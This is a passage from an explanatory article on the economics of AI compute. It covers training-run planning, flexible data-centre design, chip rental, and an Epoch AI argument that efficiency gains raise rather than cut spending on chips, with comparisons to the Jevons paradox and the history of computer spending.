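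The two plans break even when software improves about 6.3x a year, well inside the range of current estimates. Shorter runs also let the developer release a product every few months and learn from each one. But they may miss gains that appear only in very large models. Each new run needs its own preparation, and engineers may have to repeat much of the post-training.

The other way to stay flexible is to build clusters that suit many kinds of work. Nadella warned that a company whose network fits only one model design would have to replace it after one "MoE-like breakthrough" (MoE stands for mixture of experts). Microsoft therefore designed its new Fairwater data centres to train models, generate data and serve customers, and it connects sites so they can work on the same run. One building has about five million network connections. A general network probably costs more than one built for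 a single model design, and some of its capacity may go unused.

A developer that can rent out spare chips loses less money if a better method makes its planned training run too large. SpaceX, for example, rents out part of its data-centre capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. However, renting out chips works best when only one company has too many of them. If a new method spreads and the whole industry needs less compute, rental prices will fall.

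### Does efficiency reduce spending on compute?

Whether that happens depends on how developers and customers respond to greater efficiency. After DeepSeek trained V3 with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models, many commentators predicted that AI companies would buy fewer chips. An essay from Epoch AI argues that the companies will probably buy more, for two reasons.

One reason is the performance effect, which makes a large training run more attractive because the same chips now produce a more capable model. This effect applies to methods that still help at the largest scale, which according to the essay should include DeepSeek's changes to V3's architecture. It applies much less to distillation. The other is the substitution effect. When AI services become cheaper or better, customers use more of them, often in place of things such as human labour.

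When the price of AI falls, spending on it rises only if the extra use outweighs the saving. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model, if the price of AI falls to a fraction p of what it was, spending on AI relative to everything else changes by a factor of p^(1 − σ). If the price falls to a tenth, for example, relative spending doubles when σ is 1.3, stays the same when σ is 1, and halves when σ is 0.7.

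The essay's evidence that σ is above 1 is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while methods were becoming much more efficient. This disproves the claim that efficiency must reduce spending, but does not show that efficiency caused the increase. Companies might have bought more chips anyway, because larger models were useful and investors had money to spend.

OpenAI's spending fits the same pattern, since a more efficient method reduced the size of one final training run without reducing the company's total demand for chips. Reasoning methods allowed OpenAI to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI expected OpenAI's spending on research and development compute to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The company then committed about $50 billion to compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

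In other markets, greater efficiency has had mixed effects on consumption. More efficient use of water has often increased it, while more economical cars have mostly saved fuel. Supporters of the argument often cite the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption. According to the Epoch AI essay, this is a weak analogy because most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces consumption overall.

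Computers are a closer comparison. Spending on computing rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent of US economic output in 2000, while the cost of computation fell enormously. After the dot-com crash that year, the share fell, and it is now about 0.6 percent. Once most people had a computer and a phone, cheaper computing no longer led them to spend a larger share of their income on it. The same could happen with AI once everyone who wants a good chatbot has one.

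The essay predicts that AI will escape this limit if it can do a large part of human work. Wages make up about 60 percent of US economic output, 100 times the share of computing hardware, so AI would have much more spending to replace. But a developer ordering chips for a training run in 18 months cannot count on this forecast, because it depends on future capabilities.

Money and construction also limit how fast spending can grow. AI companies' investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and speeding up the buildout further would require dramatic economic changes. If a new method suddenly made chips ten times more useful, developers would want more, but for the first year or two they would mostly have to use chips they had already ordered.
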